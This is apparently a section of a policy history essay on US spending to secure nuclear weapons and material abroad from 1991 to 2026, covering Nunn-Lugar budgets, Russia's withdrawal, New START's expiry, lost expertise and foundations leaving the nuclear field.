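Spending on purely nuclear work grew too. Wier and Bunn (2007), in *Funding for U.S. Efforts to Improve Controls Over Nuclear Weapons*, added up what the Defense, Energy and State departments spent on securing nuclear weapons, material and expertise abroad. They found that spending rose steadily after inflation from 1992, apart from one-time spending on Russian uranium and plutonium in the late 1990s. Annual spending reached $1.12 billion in fiscal year 2006 and $1.32 billion in 2008, the latter according to Newman and Bunn (2009) in a report of the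 same title. Both teams wanted Congress to spend more, so they had no reason to exaggerate how much it was already spending.

These budgets were still small by Washington's standards. Newman and Bunn calculated that all American programmes to prevent nuclear terrorism together cost less than a quarter of 1% of the defence budget. They estimated that an initial investment of 1–2% of one year's defence spending could greatly reduce the risk of theft at every nuclear stockpile in the world.

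### What kept the money flowing

Programme managers could tell Congress what they had done and how much remained. By December 2009 Lugar could list 7,514 warheads, 768 long-range missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines that the programme had eliminated or put out of action. The Energy Department listed 105 Russian sites with 243 buildings that might need better security. The buildings held about 600 tonnes of nuclear material, enough for roughly 41,000 warheads. By September 2007 the department had finished work on 193 buildings.

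In 2006 the department stopped measuring progress by the share of nuclear material it had secured and began reporting the share of buildings secured. More than 80% of the material was at 11 of the 105 sites, so work at many smaller sites could raise that share without protecting much more material.

The number of scientists supported was a similarly weak measure of success. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow funded weapons scientists in the hope that a legitimate income would keep them from selling their knowledge. By 2010 it had supported more than 70,000 people, but most of them spent fewer than 50 days a year on its projects. In 1995 American government auditors found that some of the scientists might still be employed at institutes that did weapons work. The State Department replied that it had meant the grants to supplement their salaries, not replace them.

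Congress also has a reason to stop funding a countable task once it is complete. The Arms Control Association reported that funding to close Russia's last plutonium-producing reactors would fall from $141.3 million in 2009 to $24.5 million in 2010 because the project was nearly done. For fiscal year 2013, the Energy Department asked for $311 million to protect nuclear material, down from $570 million the year before, and attributed most of the reduction to completed work.

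Support from both parties protected the programme while work remained. Gloria Duffy, who had helped to run it in the 1990s, wrote in The Commonwealth in 2016 that every administration from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama had continued it. But in 1995 the new Republican majority in the House questioned many of the projects, and the House armed services committee cut the request for the following year from $371 million to $200 million. House and Senate negotiators settled on $300 million, and Congress banned spending the money on officers' housing or environmental cleanup. The House also tried for several years to stop the chemical weapons plant. It succeeded for fiscal year 2000, but Congress still approved the full $475.5 million that the administration had requested for the programme.

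In fiscal year 1996, when the Defense programme shrank, the Energy Department took over its project to protect nuclear material, with about $70 million, and the State Department took over its science centre, with $33 million. Total spending rose in nominal terms. From then on, three departments had their own staff and budget lines for threat reduction. Wier and Bunn complain that nobody in the government ever considered these budgets together, and that such small programmes could get lost among a department's other concerns. But the split also made the whole effort harder to cut, because an opponent had to persuade several committees in each chamber.

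The American nuclear weapons laboratories and private contractors also stood to lose work if the programmes closed. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) describes how laboratory scientists began working with Russian colleagues before most of the official money arrived, and traces the first funds to a share of each laboratory's budget that its director could spend freely. The Defense Department also hired American companies to move and dismantle weapons. How much the laboratories' and contractors' interest in this work influenced Congress is uncertain, because members who added money usually gave the danger of theft or terrorism as their reason.

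Work could slow even when its funding held up. The same article argues that cooperation on nuclear material stalled in the late 1990s, as officials in both countries took control away from the scientists. Yet the Energy Department's budget for this work more than doubled between 1996 and 2001, even after inflation. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead storage sites, but Russia's defence ministry insisted on installing it itself and made little progress. Newman and Bunn believed that secrecy, complacency and bureaucracy held back most programmes more than a lack of money did.

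### New reasons after September 2001

In mid-2001, Bleek reported in *Bush Seeks Cuts in Pentagon Threat Reduction Programs* that George W. Bush's first budget requested $403 million for the Defense programme, about 9% less than the year before. The administration also planned to cut more than $100 million from the Energy Department's nonproliferation work. Members of Congress objected, and in March the White House began a review of all threat-reduction programmes. Early reports suggested that the reviewers might recommend shrinking or ending some of them.

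After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added $150 million by the end of the year for the Energy Department's protection of nuclear material, whose budget had been $169 million the year before. The White House published its review on December 27 and now judged that most of the threat-reduction programmes worked well. Bleek's *Threat Reduction Boosted By Policy Review, Spending Bills* describes this change of direction. In February 2002, the administration asked for an increase in funding.

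The programme would probably have survived without the attacks. Congress was resisting the cuts before September, and in January 2001 an Energy Department task force had already called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the country's "most urgent unmet national security threat". But the attacks made it much easier to ask for more money. Wier and Bunn found that in each of the following years Congress gave more than the administration had requested. For fiscal year 2008 a House committee voted for $832 million to protect nuclear material, more than twice the request, and described the programme as on the "front line" of the war on terror. The final figure was $624 million.

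The new reason also changed what the government funded. It spent much of the extra $150 million on detecting smuggled material and securing radioactive sources that terrorists might put in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radiation. Meanwhile, the Defense Department's budget for eliminating Russian missiles, bombers and submarines fell from $133 million in fiscal year 2002 to $58 million in 2004. Public fear had revived spending on nuclear danger, but people feared a single stolen bomb rather than the thousands of weapons that governments still controlled.

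In June 2002 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, created the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The United States promised up to $10 billion over ten years, which officials could cite when arguing for funding. American programmes already cost nearly $1 billion a year, so the promise did more to preserve existing spending than to raise it.

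In April 2009 President Obama announced in Prague that the United States would lead an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. The budget a month later contained almost no new money for this effort. Newman and Bunn put the request for nuclear work abroad at $1.29 billion, the same as the year before and $30 million less than in 2008. The administration was still planning the effort, and it hesitated to request money for work that other countries had not yet agreed to allow.

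When the administration did ask for a large increase, Congress failed to pass a normal budget. A temporary spending law held most programmes at the previous year's level, according to a January 2011 post in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nunn-Lugar* archive. Nuclear security programmes, which work to prevent nuclear theft, therefore went without a planned increase of $320 million. The law made an exception for maintaining American warheads, which received $624 million more. The administration had lobbied for that exception to win votes for New START, a treaty with Russia that limits long-range weapons.

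### The end of a separate arms control agency

In April 1999 the government merged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department. Congress had created the agency during the first wave of public alarm. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had wanted for years to cut the number of foreign policy agencies. That October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have extended the 1963 ban to underground explosions.

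Neither event reduced the threat-reduction budgets. Congress approved $475.5 million for the Defense programme in fiscal year 2000, which began the same month as the Senate's vote. This was the largest sum it authorised before 2011. The treaty's defeat did not bring protesters back either. The mass movement of the early 1980s had come soon after SALT II failed, but Benedict recalled that it was hard to get the public's attention for national security until September 2001.

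Staff at the separate arms control agency could argue for agreements when larger departments had other priorities, because their careers did not depend on generals or diplomats. The agency had not protected threat-reduction budgets, and it had never managed most of the work in Russia. After the merger, many of the same specialists continued their work, but they answered to a secretary of state who had to weigh arms control against everything else in foreign policy.

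An independent agency could not have saved the test ban treaty, which fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Losing such an agency would do slower damage that is harder to see in a budget. Fewer people would have the standing to propose a negotiation or object when officials let an agreement lapse.

Institutionalization thus sustained threat reduction but not arms control advice within the same decade. Threat reduction produced visible results and contracts for American companies, and conservatives could support it because it removed Russian weapons. The arms control agency mainly produced advice, which often favoured limits on American weapons too. Its legal status and permanent staff could not protect it once influential members of Congress no longer wanted it.

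### Was this only a Soviet emergency?

The growth in these budgets may be weak evidence of lasting concern if the money served a temporary emergency. The Soviet collapse left poorly guarded weapons in a country that could not afford to secure them, and a rival government had an obvious interest in paying to do so. On this view, rising budgets after 1991 show only that the government responded to a crisis, and a danger that has not caused a crisis should not be expected to prompt a similar burst of spending.

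The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument. The Congressional Research Service dates the end of the sense of immediate crisis to 1992 and 1993, but the largest budgets came about fifteen years later. In the mid-1990s, Russia's weak economy and reports of nuclear material on the European black market gave supporters a reason to continue the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001) reports that by March 2001, six months before the September 11 attacks, many people already saw the programme as part of a broader effort against the spread of weapons.

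The programme also expanded slowly beyond the former Soviet Union, the region for which Congress had created it. In 2002 the House refused to let the Defense Department spend $50 million outside the region. Congress agreed a year later, but only for short projects. The administration first used this permission in 2004, to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. Congress removed the time limit in its defence law for fiscal year 2008. By 2013 the Defense Department was spending roughly as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

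The objection is stronger for nuclear weapons alone. The Defense Department's budget for preventing the spread of biological weapons rose from $17 million in fiscal year 2002 to $260 million in 2012, and officials planned to extend the work to Africa. Without this growth, the department's programme would have shrunk considerably as it finished its work on Soviet missiles. An organization that finds new tasks can keep its money while giving less attention to the danger that first justified it, and its total budget won't show that change.

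The record suggests that officials kept threat reduction going for two decades without a mass movement because they had specific work to finish and found new reasons to continue as old ones weakened. They were less persistent in seeking limits on the weapons that governments meant to keep. Much of the remaining nuclear work depended on access to Russian sites, and the agreement that gave American staff and contractors legal protection there would expire in June 2013.

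## 2012–2026: Russia withdraws, treaties lapse and government expertise is lost

Russia ended the Pentagon's threat reduction projects on its territory in 2013, most of the Energy Department's at the end of 2014, and cooperation on research reactors in 2016. American spending to prevent nuclear theft had begun to fall before most of that work stopped, and it kept falling while world leaders held summits on nuclear security. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. By then the United States had lost some of the officials it would need to negotiate and verify a new one.

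### Russia leaves the joint programmes

In 2005 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to finish all nuclear security work in Russia by 2008, but Russia let the work continue past that date, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. In October 2012 Russia refused to sign an American draft extending the "umbrella agreement", the legal basis for Nunn-Lugar projects. Collina reported in *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* that the US government still hoped to change Russia's mind.

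Russian officials told the Americans that Russia no longer needed their money and stressed the importance of guarding state secrets, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*. A source in the Russian defence ministry estimated that replacing the money would cost $300–400 million a year, according to a newspaper report summarized by Harvard's Belfer Center. Russia could afford that by then, though it could not have in 1992.

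The two governments agreed on a narrower arrangement in June 2013. *Cutting Too Deep* (Bunn, Roth and Tobey, 2014) explains that the arrangement left out the Russian defence ministry, so the Pentagon lost its legal basis for working with the Russian military. The Energy Department could continue working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, and the two had planned many projects through 2018.

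Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 ended most of these projects as well. The United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, and in December Congress withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia. That month Russian officials told their American counterparts in Moscow that Rosatom would accept no more help. Bunn told PRI (2015), a public radio network, that Russian leaders could no longer risk saying that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) notes that the projects had been winding down for some time.

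Eight Rosatom sites with weapons-usable material did not get the upgrades the Energy Department had planned, and American money for maintaining earlier upgrades also stopped, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The environmental group Bellona lists joint work at 18 civilian facilities among the losses. A few projects survived, such as returning Russian-made bomb-grade uranium from third countries. In October 2016 Russia suspended a research agreement and ended work on converting its reactors to safer fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

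An Energy Department spokesman said in 2015 that Russia would pay for the cancelled security work itself, but nobody outside Russia can easily check whether it did. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Energy Department had completed many of its planned improvements, but that little was known about whether Russia had maintained them. The smaller American budget therefore doesn't prove that total spending on guarding Russian material fell, but it does mean that Americans lost most of their information about how well the material was guarded.

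### Finished work, a missing partner and other priorities

Budgets may have shrunk because the government had finished the job, because a partner had left, or because officials had come to care more about something else. The budget request for fiscal year 2015 helps distinguish these explanations because the Obama administration sent it to Congress in March 2014, nine months before Rosatom closed its sites. The administration asked for $555 million to secure nuclear and radioactive material abroad, down from $700 million in 2014 and $766 million in 2013. The Energy Department's share was $534 million, though the administration's 2011 budget had projected that this share alone would exceed $1.1 billion by 2015.

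Some funding fell because projects were complete. The Pentagon had finished a large storage facility for nuclear material at Mayak in Russia and had upgraded security at warhead sites, so it no longer needed to pay for construction. The Energy Department attributed part of its reduction to the end of President Obama's four-year effort to secure vulnerable nuclear material, which finished in 2013 and which officials called a success.

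That explanation seems unlikely to account for the whole cut, because the department's experts had proposed more work. In May 2013 the team that removed nuclear material from civilian sites drew up a plan to collect another 1,500 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium and plutonium by 2016, including all such material in eight more countries. The administration adopted a target of less than 700 kilograms. Weapons-usable material remained in hundreds of buildings and bunkers in about 30 countries.

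Bunn and colleagues attribute most of the difference between those two targets to an assumption that South Africa and Belarus would not soon give up their bomb-grade uranium. But officials confirmed that the requested budget would not cover the removals even if those governments agreed. A partner government's refusal can thus lead to a cut that outlasts the refusal, because money that nobody can spend this year goes elsewhere and no budget is ready when that government changes its mind.

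There is unusually direct evidence of competing priorities. A 2013 budget law capped the Energy Department's spending, and the administration then asked for $534 million more for warheads and $399 million less for nonproliferation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) handles both, and briefing material for Congress said that nonproliferation had to shrink "due to the need to fund higher NNSA priorities". An assistant defence secretary said "We are accepting some risk" when asked whether the cuts had delayed any goals.

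More than half of the $399 million, however, was due to a plant for turning surplus American plutonium into reactor fuel. The plant had become so expensive, at roughly $30 billion over its lifetime, that the administration wanted to stop building it. Pausing this failing domestic project did not make any foreign stockpile less secure.

*Cutting Too Deep* urged Congress to restore at least $100 million of a proposed $147 million cut to the Energy Department's nuclear security programmes. If that figure is right, completed work and unwilling partners explain at most about a third of the cut. The figure may be high, because Tobey, a co-author, had run these programmes and two foundations that supported nuclear security paid for the research. But the department's lists of postponed projects support the paper's main point that the cut would also delay work that could go ahead. The lists include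 fences and entry controls at Russian plants, radiation detectors at ten sites in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and most of a promised contribution to a training centre in China.

### Four summits and their promises

National leaders had not stopped paying attention to nuclear security. Obama invited heads of government to a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, and they met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Each summit gave governments a deadline, since their leaders would want something to announce. Between 2009 and 2013, thirteen countries gave up all their bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The removal programme was older than the summits, so some of these removals would have happened anyway.

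The Obama administration proposed cuts to nuclear security funding while the summits were still being held. In March 2014 Obama told the leaders at The Hague "not to relax, but rather accelerate our efforts". That same month, his administration asked Congress to cut nuclear security funding by 21%. Less than two months before the last summit, it requested $118 million less for nonproliferation than Congress had approved the year before, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A president's sincere concern about a problem may not be enough to protect its funding when it competes with a larger programme in the same department.

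Russia did not attend the 2016 summit. The Hudson Institute reports that Russia's foreign ministry objected to "outside interference" in the work of international organizations and said Russia would concentrate on strengthening the IAEA instead. The IAEA had less power to act than this implied, and its meetings attracted much less publicity than the summits did.

At the last summit, leaders adopted action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two international partnerships to continue their unfinished work. Some countries also set up a contact group of senior officials to keep meeting. The most durable result was an amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which took effect in May 2016, a month after the summit, once enough countries had ratified it. The amendment requires the countries that ratified it to protect nuclear material inside their own borders,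 and it has no expiry date.

Voluntary promises were more vulnerable after the summits ended, because leaders would no longer have to report their progress to each other every two years. *Securing Nuclear Weapons and Materials Worldwide*, a Harvard policy brief written after the summits, described security systems that nobody had tested realistically against intelligent thieves and sites that still held nuclear material they had little need for. These problems are evidence that the work was unfinished when the summits ended, but more summits might not have finished it, because Russia, which had the largest stockpile, had already left.

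### The budget against its peak

Congress gave the Energy Department's core nonproliferation programmes $1.88 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has requested $1.69 billion for 2027. The equivalent programmes received $2.22 billion in 2013, or about $3.06 billion in 2025 dollars, which was close to their peak. After inflation, the 2026 funding is 38% below the 2013 level and the 2027 request is 45% below. Both comparisons leave out counterterrorism and emergency response, which the nonproliferation account did not include in 2013.

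The total does not show the large differences between types of work. The table's 2013 figures come from Bunn and colleagues and are converted into 2025 dollars using consumer prices. The later figures come from the Congressional Research Service and are in current dollars. The categories changed, so the rows match only approximately.

| Type of work ($ million) | 2013 | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
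|---|---|---|---|
| Securing and removing material, detecting smuggling | 1,368 | 853 | 656 |
| Research and development | 581 | 809 | 819 |
| Export controls, inspections support and verification | 197 | 212 | 214 |
| Plutonium disposal projects | 916 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 3,062 | 1,884 | 1,690 |

(Rounding explains a small difference in one total.)

Plutonium disposal accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in funding from 2013 to 2026. Without it, the decline is only 13%, so the 2013 peak is a misleading measure of how much the government does to prevent nuclear theft or the spread of weapons. Funding for research has grown by 39%, but funding for securing and removing material, the work most like the old Nunn-Lugar programmes, has fallen by 38%, and the request would cut it to less than half its 2013 level. The true decline in that work is probably somewhat larger, because the later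 figures in that row include some disposal of surplus American material.

The request may exaggerate the immediate loss, because Congress gave the programme that guards material and detects smuggling more for 2026 than the administration had sought, and the agency says it will still be spending the extra money in 2027. But the House Appropriations Committee voted to give the whole nonproliferation account 13% less than the administration requested. It said it wanted to "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States", which is an argument that other countries should pay, whether or not the work is finished. Congress had not completed its 2027 spending bills in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its drafts.

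Much of the decline came early, so neither the Trump administrations nor the war in Ukraine can be the main cause. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated in 2016 that Obama's final budget request for core programmes was $760 million less, adjusted for inflation, than their funding five years earlier.

### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* describes how inspectors could arrive at short notice and count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

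The treaty weakened long before it expired. The two countries halted inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Sam Nunn co-founded. The State Department later judged that Russia had not exceeded the limits by a large margin, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

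In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. That day President Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

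Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". It points out that the three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. Formal negotiations had not begun by early December.

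The Federation of American Scientists says in *The Aftermath* that the American and Russian deployed arsenals could nearly double if every available missile and bomber carried its maximum load. It thinks a full increase is highly unlikely but expects some gradual additions. If those happen, a flat budget for prevention would not keep up with the growing danger.

The expiry of New START also allows a rough test of an idea from the earlier record. If a treaty milestone reassures people and reduces their interest, losing a treaty might alarm them and bring money back. In the first budget request after the expiry, in April 2026, the administration instead asked for 35% more for warheads and 10% less for core nonproliferation programmes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had opposed a similar combination the year before, arguing that the spread of weapons would also make deterrence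 harder.

The budget is weak evidence about public reaction, because officials had drafted most of it before the treaty ended. Public reaction may also come later, as the freeze campaign took a few years to grow after SALT II failed. The budget does show that fear of an unconstrained rival can raise spending on weapons without raising spending on prevention.

### How the government lost expertise

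Much of the government's knowledge of these subjects belongs to people who learned it during the 1990s. An engineer who was 30 when the first Nunn-Lugar teams went to Russia turned 64 in 2026. Some of this group would have retired under any administration, but younger colleagues could not gain the same experience because joint work ended, and they have had no Russian storage sites to visit since 2014.

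Sudden dismissals in 2025 added to these gradual losses. On February 13 the Energy Department began dismissing staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration during a wider purge of federal employees. Officials told the Associated Press that up to 350 people had lost their jobs, while the department put the number below 50. By the following night the agency's acting head had withdrawn all but 28 of the dismissals. Managers had trouble reaching some of the people they wanted back, because those employees had lost access to their work email.

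Even 350 people would have been more than a sixth of the agency's federal staff, based on the 1,992 full-time posts in its latest budget request. But many of those dismissed worked on warheads, and most returned, so the direct loss to nuclear risk work was small. The effect on recruitment and decisions to retire could be larger, but is hard to measure. The agency has now requested 10% more for salaries, but the House Appropriations Committee has declined to provide the increase. Senators have also questioned the agency about cuts to its nonproliferation staff.

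The State Department's losses were more lasting. It laid off more than 1,300 people in July 2025 as part of a reorganization that also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. That total covers the whole department and doesn't show how many nuclear specialists left. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that cuts at the State Department, the nonproliferation office and the office that coordinates American intelligence have left the government less able to carry out a successor to New START, even if the politics allowed one.

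The merger of the two bureaus left one fewer senior official to argue for this work, as the absorption of the independent arms control agency had in 1999.

Inspection is one skill that lapses without use. A new employee can learn the terms of New START by reading it, but needs practice to recognize when a host is hiding something or to settle a dispute with a Russian officer at a missile silo. Nobody who joined the American inspection teams after March 2020 has carried out a New START inspection. The commission where the two sides resolved technical disagreements also stopped meeting, so diplomats have lost practice too.

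Rebuilding expertise takes longer than cutting it. An official can dismiss a specialist in a day, but a replacement needs a security clearance and then years of work beside experienced colleagues. If those colleagues have left, nobody can teach the recruit. Students also notice which careers end badly and choose others, so fewer candidates are available when the money returns. If an office lost ten people with 20 years' experience each and replaced them all the next day, the recruits would be useful within a few years, but the office would need two decades to regain the same total experience.

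Contacts abroad are also being lost as the Rosatom staff and American laboratory scientists who worked together until 2014 retire. A future agreement may have to start with people who don't know each other.

Some capacity remains. The nonproliferation programmes rely heavily on the national laboratories, whose scientists are mostly contractors and were not part of the February dismissals. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes money to refurbish a site in Texas where scientists test ways of monitoring warheads for future treaties, and $4.5 million for a graduate fellowship and related training. Analysts still watch Russian forces by satellite and other remote means. The finding that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit came from these methods rather than from inspections. Satellites can count silos and bombers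 well, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

### What survived

The IAEA's inspectors kept their jobs throughout this period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and each has a separate agreement with the agency that stays in force regardless of relations between the United States and Russia. Nearly every IAEA member pays for the inspections through assessed dues, so no single government can end them by leaving. Even Russia, which disliked the summits, wanted the IAEA to do more, because Russia has a seat on the agency's board. The US nonproliferation budget request for 2027 still lists support for the agency as a priority.

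Member states pay dues to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but its budget has still been frozen and some payments have arrived late. Its mandate to inspect does not guarantee access either. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. But the agency could continue inspections in other countries and so maintain its staff's skills.

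The organization that monitors nuclear tests has also survived, which is more surprising. It exists to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999 and which has never entered into force. Its member states still pay assessed dues, and its stations around the world still monitor for explosions. An inspectorate can therefore survive without a binding treaty. The stations give every member data that few could collect alone, and many governments share the cost. New START's inspections involved only two governments, each inspecting the other, and stopped when the two no longer agreed to them.

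## 1991–2026: Foundations leave the nuclear field

Most of the large foundations that funded nuclear work eventually stopped. The W. Alton Jones Foundation left in 2000, Ford announced its departure in 2009, Hewlett closed a temporary programme in the mid-2010s, and MacArthur made its last grants in 2022. Other donors made up for the earlier departures within a few years, but a larger share of the money then came from MacArthur, so the field lost more funding when MacArthur left.

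### W. Alton Jones and the smaller donors

The Rockefeller Foundation's withdrawal in the mid-1990s cost the field only about $1 million a year, according to Benedict, and Ford increased its grants at around the same time. The field lost far more when the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in 2000. Jones had given $10–12 million a year, or 25–30% of the roughly $40 million that Benedict estimated the whole field received. The John Merck Fund, which had averaged about $1.1 million a year, turned to other subjects at about the same time.

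Benedict, who was running MacArthur's programme, said that during the shortage foundations increasingly paid for specific projects lasting one to three years and less often for an organization's general costs. Grantees' staff spent more time writing proposals and reporting results, and their organizations could become "hollowed out" and less able to raise money later.

### Ted Turner's shares

One donor briefly seemed likely to more than replace the Jones money. In January 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn announced the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Turner recalled thinking, like everyone else, that after the Cold War "we no longer had to worry about nuclear annihilation", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat* reports that Turner promised $50 million a year for five years. That was more than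 all the foundations together were giving to the field.

Turner made the pledge in shares of AOL Time Warner, the media company that then owned CNN. By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value and the initiative was short of cash, according to AccessWDUN (2002), a local news site in Georgia. According to Benedict, the initiative's funding fell from about $50 million a year at the start to about $25 million by 2003.

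The fall in the share price was more than large enough to cause this reduction. After an 80% fall, shares that had been worth $250 million would have sold for about $50 million, the amount Turner had planned to give in a single year. If the initiative's funding had fallen in proportion to the share price, it would have dropped to about $10 million a year. Turner may have reduced the loss by selling early. CNN/Money's *Turner sells more AOL shares* (2002) reported that Turner sold 10 million shares in late May and then, while the shares still traded at about $16.50, joined a plan to sell more for philanthropy. The investor Warren Buffett joined the initiative in October, and Nunn hoped this would attract other donors.

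The share price does not explain everything, however. InternetNews' *AOL Time Warner's Year-End Whammy* estimated in early 2003 that Turner still owned about 132 million shares. They would have been worth about $2.2 billion at the June 2002 price, and even at half that price, more than four times the original pledge. Turner could have made up the initiative's loss with more shares, although the slide had also hurt the other charities he supported. The initiative's budget was still low long after the crash, at $17–18 million in 2015 according to GiveWell, about 74% less than in 2001 after adjusting for inflation. Turner's five-year promise would have run out long before then regardless of the share price.

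"Up until now, we have basically been using Ted's money," Sam Nunn said of the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2002. Ted Turner supplied nearly all of its budget, and his wealth was concentrated in one company's shares, so a fall in their price could halve the budget. Some AI safety donors hold similarly concentrated wealth.

Policy groups received less of Turner's money than they had expected, because the initiative often paid for direct action, such as moving bomb-grade uranium out of a laboratory in the former Yugoslavia. So although private spending on reducing nuclear danger rose after Jones left, many of the analysts and campaigners who had depended on Jones were worse off. Other foundations could not help much, because the fall in the stock market had reduced their endowments too. Congress added money for threat reduction after the attacks of September 2001, but foundations did not increase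 their funding comparably.

### Ford, Hewlett and the financial crisis

The typical foundation endowment lost nearly 30% of its value in 2008, but this time most of the field's donors kept giving. The Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010) reports that MacArthur and Carnegie reaffirmed their commitment in response to the recession. A foundation with a varied portfolio can keep up its grants through a bad year by drawing on its endowment, but Turner's initiative had no such reserve.

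In spring 2009, the Ford Foundation announced that it would end its international security programme, one of the most important in the field, which had paid for university centres on arms control in the 1970s. Ford made large closing grants that year, including some of the $3.8 million it gave for work on controlling weapons, so the field's funding totals did not show the loss until 2010. Two smaller donors, the Scherman Foundation and the Public Welfare Foundation, also ended their programmes in 2008 and 2009.

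New donors replaced some of this money. Hewlett began a special nuclear initiative in 2008 and gave about $3 million a year for weapons work. Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, set up a fund whose priorities included preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative $3 million in 2008 and showed no interest in giving more, but it donated again in 2021.

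Hewlett had set a time limit on its initiative from the start and did not renew it. The foundation remained a large donor to other peace and security work, awarding $17.7 million in grants in 2018, according to Social TV's *Peace and security funders awarded $377 million in 2018, study finds*. A foundation can therefore stay on a list of peace and security donors for years after it stops funding nuclear groups.

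In 2008 and 2009, five donors supplied 72% of foundation grants for controlling and eliminating weapons, a category that was mostly nuclear work. The five, in order of size, were MacArthur, Carnegie, Ploughshares, Ford and Hewlett. MacArthur, Ford and Hewlett, which have since left the field, had supplied 38% of the total.

### MacArthur's "big bet" and its last grants

When Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014, the foundation had 18 separate programmes. She ended many of them and put much of the money into four time-limited "big bets" on climate change, criminal justice, Nigeria and nuclear weapons. The nuclear programme's goal was for countries to stop producing weapons-usable material and to eliminate their existing stocks by 2025.

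MacArthur reviewed the programme in late 2020 and emailed grantees in February 2021 to say it would leave the field. "We certainly weren't expecting it," John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy in *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. MacArthur then made about $30 million in closing grants, which it called a "capstone", the last of them in 2022. Including the capstone, MacArthur gave $130.2 million to 94 organizations through the nuclear big bet.

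The closing grants gave organizations up to three years to adjust, and several of their leaders praised how MacArthur handled the process. MacArthur's staff were more critical. They told evaluators that a foundation should plan the end of a programme at its start and be clear about when the money will stop.

### How much did foundations give?

The Peace and Security Funders Group and Candid, an organization that collects data on foundation grants, have published two quite different sets of totals for nuclear grants in the same years. The best-known figures come from their online map and seem to show a collapse, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, copied the map's totals in about 2022. The other set comes from the two organizations' printed summaries.

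| Year | Printed reports ($ million) | Online map, about 2022 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 40.1 | – |
| 2009 | 35.5 | – |
| 2013 | 29.8 | – |
| 2016 | – | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 48.1 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 37, later 52 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | – | 49.8 |
| 2020 | – | 33.5 |
| 2021 | – | 27.2 |

The published figures for 2008 and 2009 come from a Peace and Security Funders Group study and cover all weapons. The 2013 and 2017 figures cover only nuclear issues. They come from the 2016 and 2019 editions of the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, which the group produced with the Foundation Center and Candid, respectively.

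Late reporting makes funding in recent years look lower than it was. Foundations are slow to submit their data, so the printed index for 2013 came out in 2016 and the one for 2017 in 2019. For 2018, Longley (2020), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*, cites a count of 1,471 peace and security grants, with $37 million going to nuclear issues. A fuller count for that year included more than 2,500 grants and raised the nuclear total to $52 million. If the map's 2021 figure was incomplete to a similar degree, the true total would have been about $38 million.

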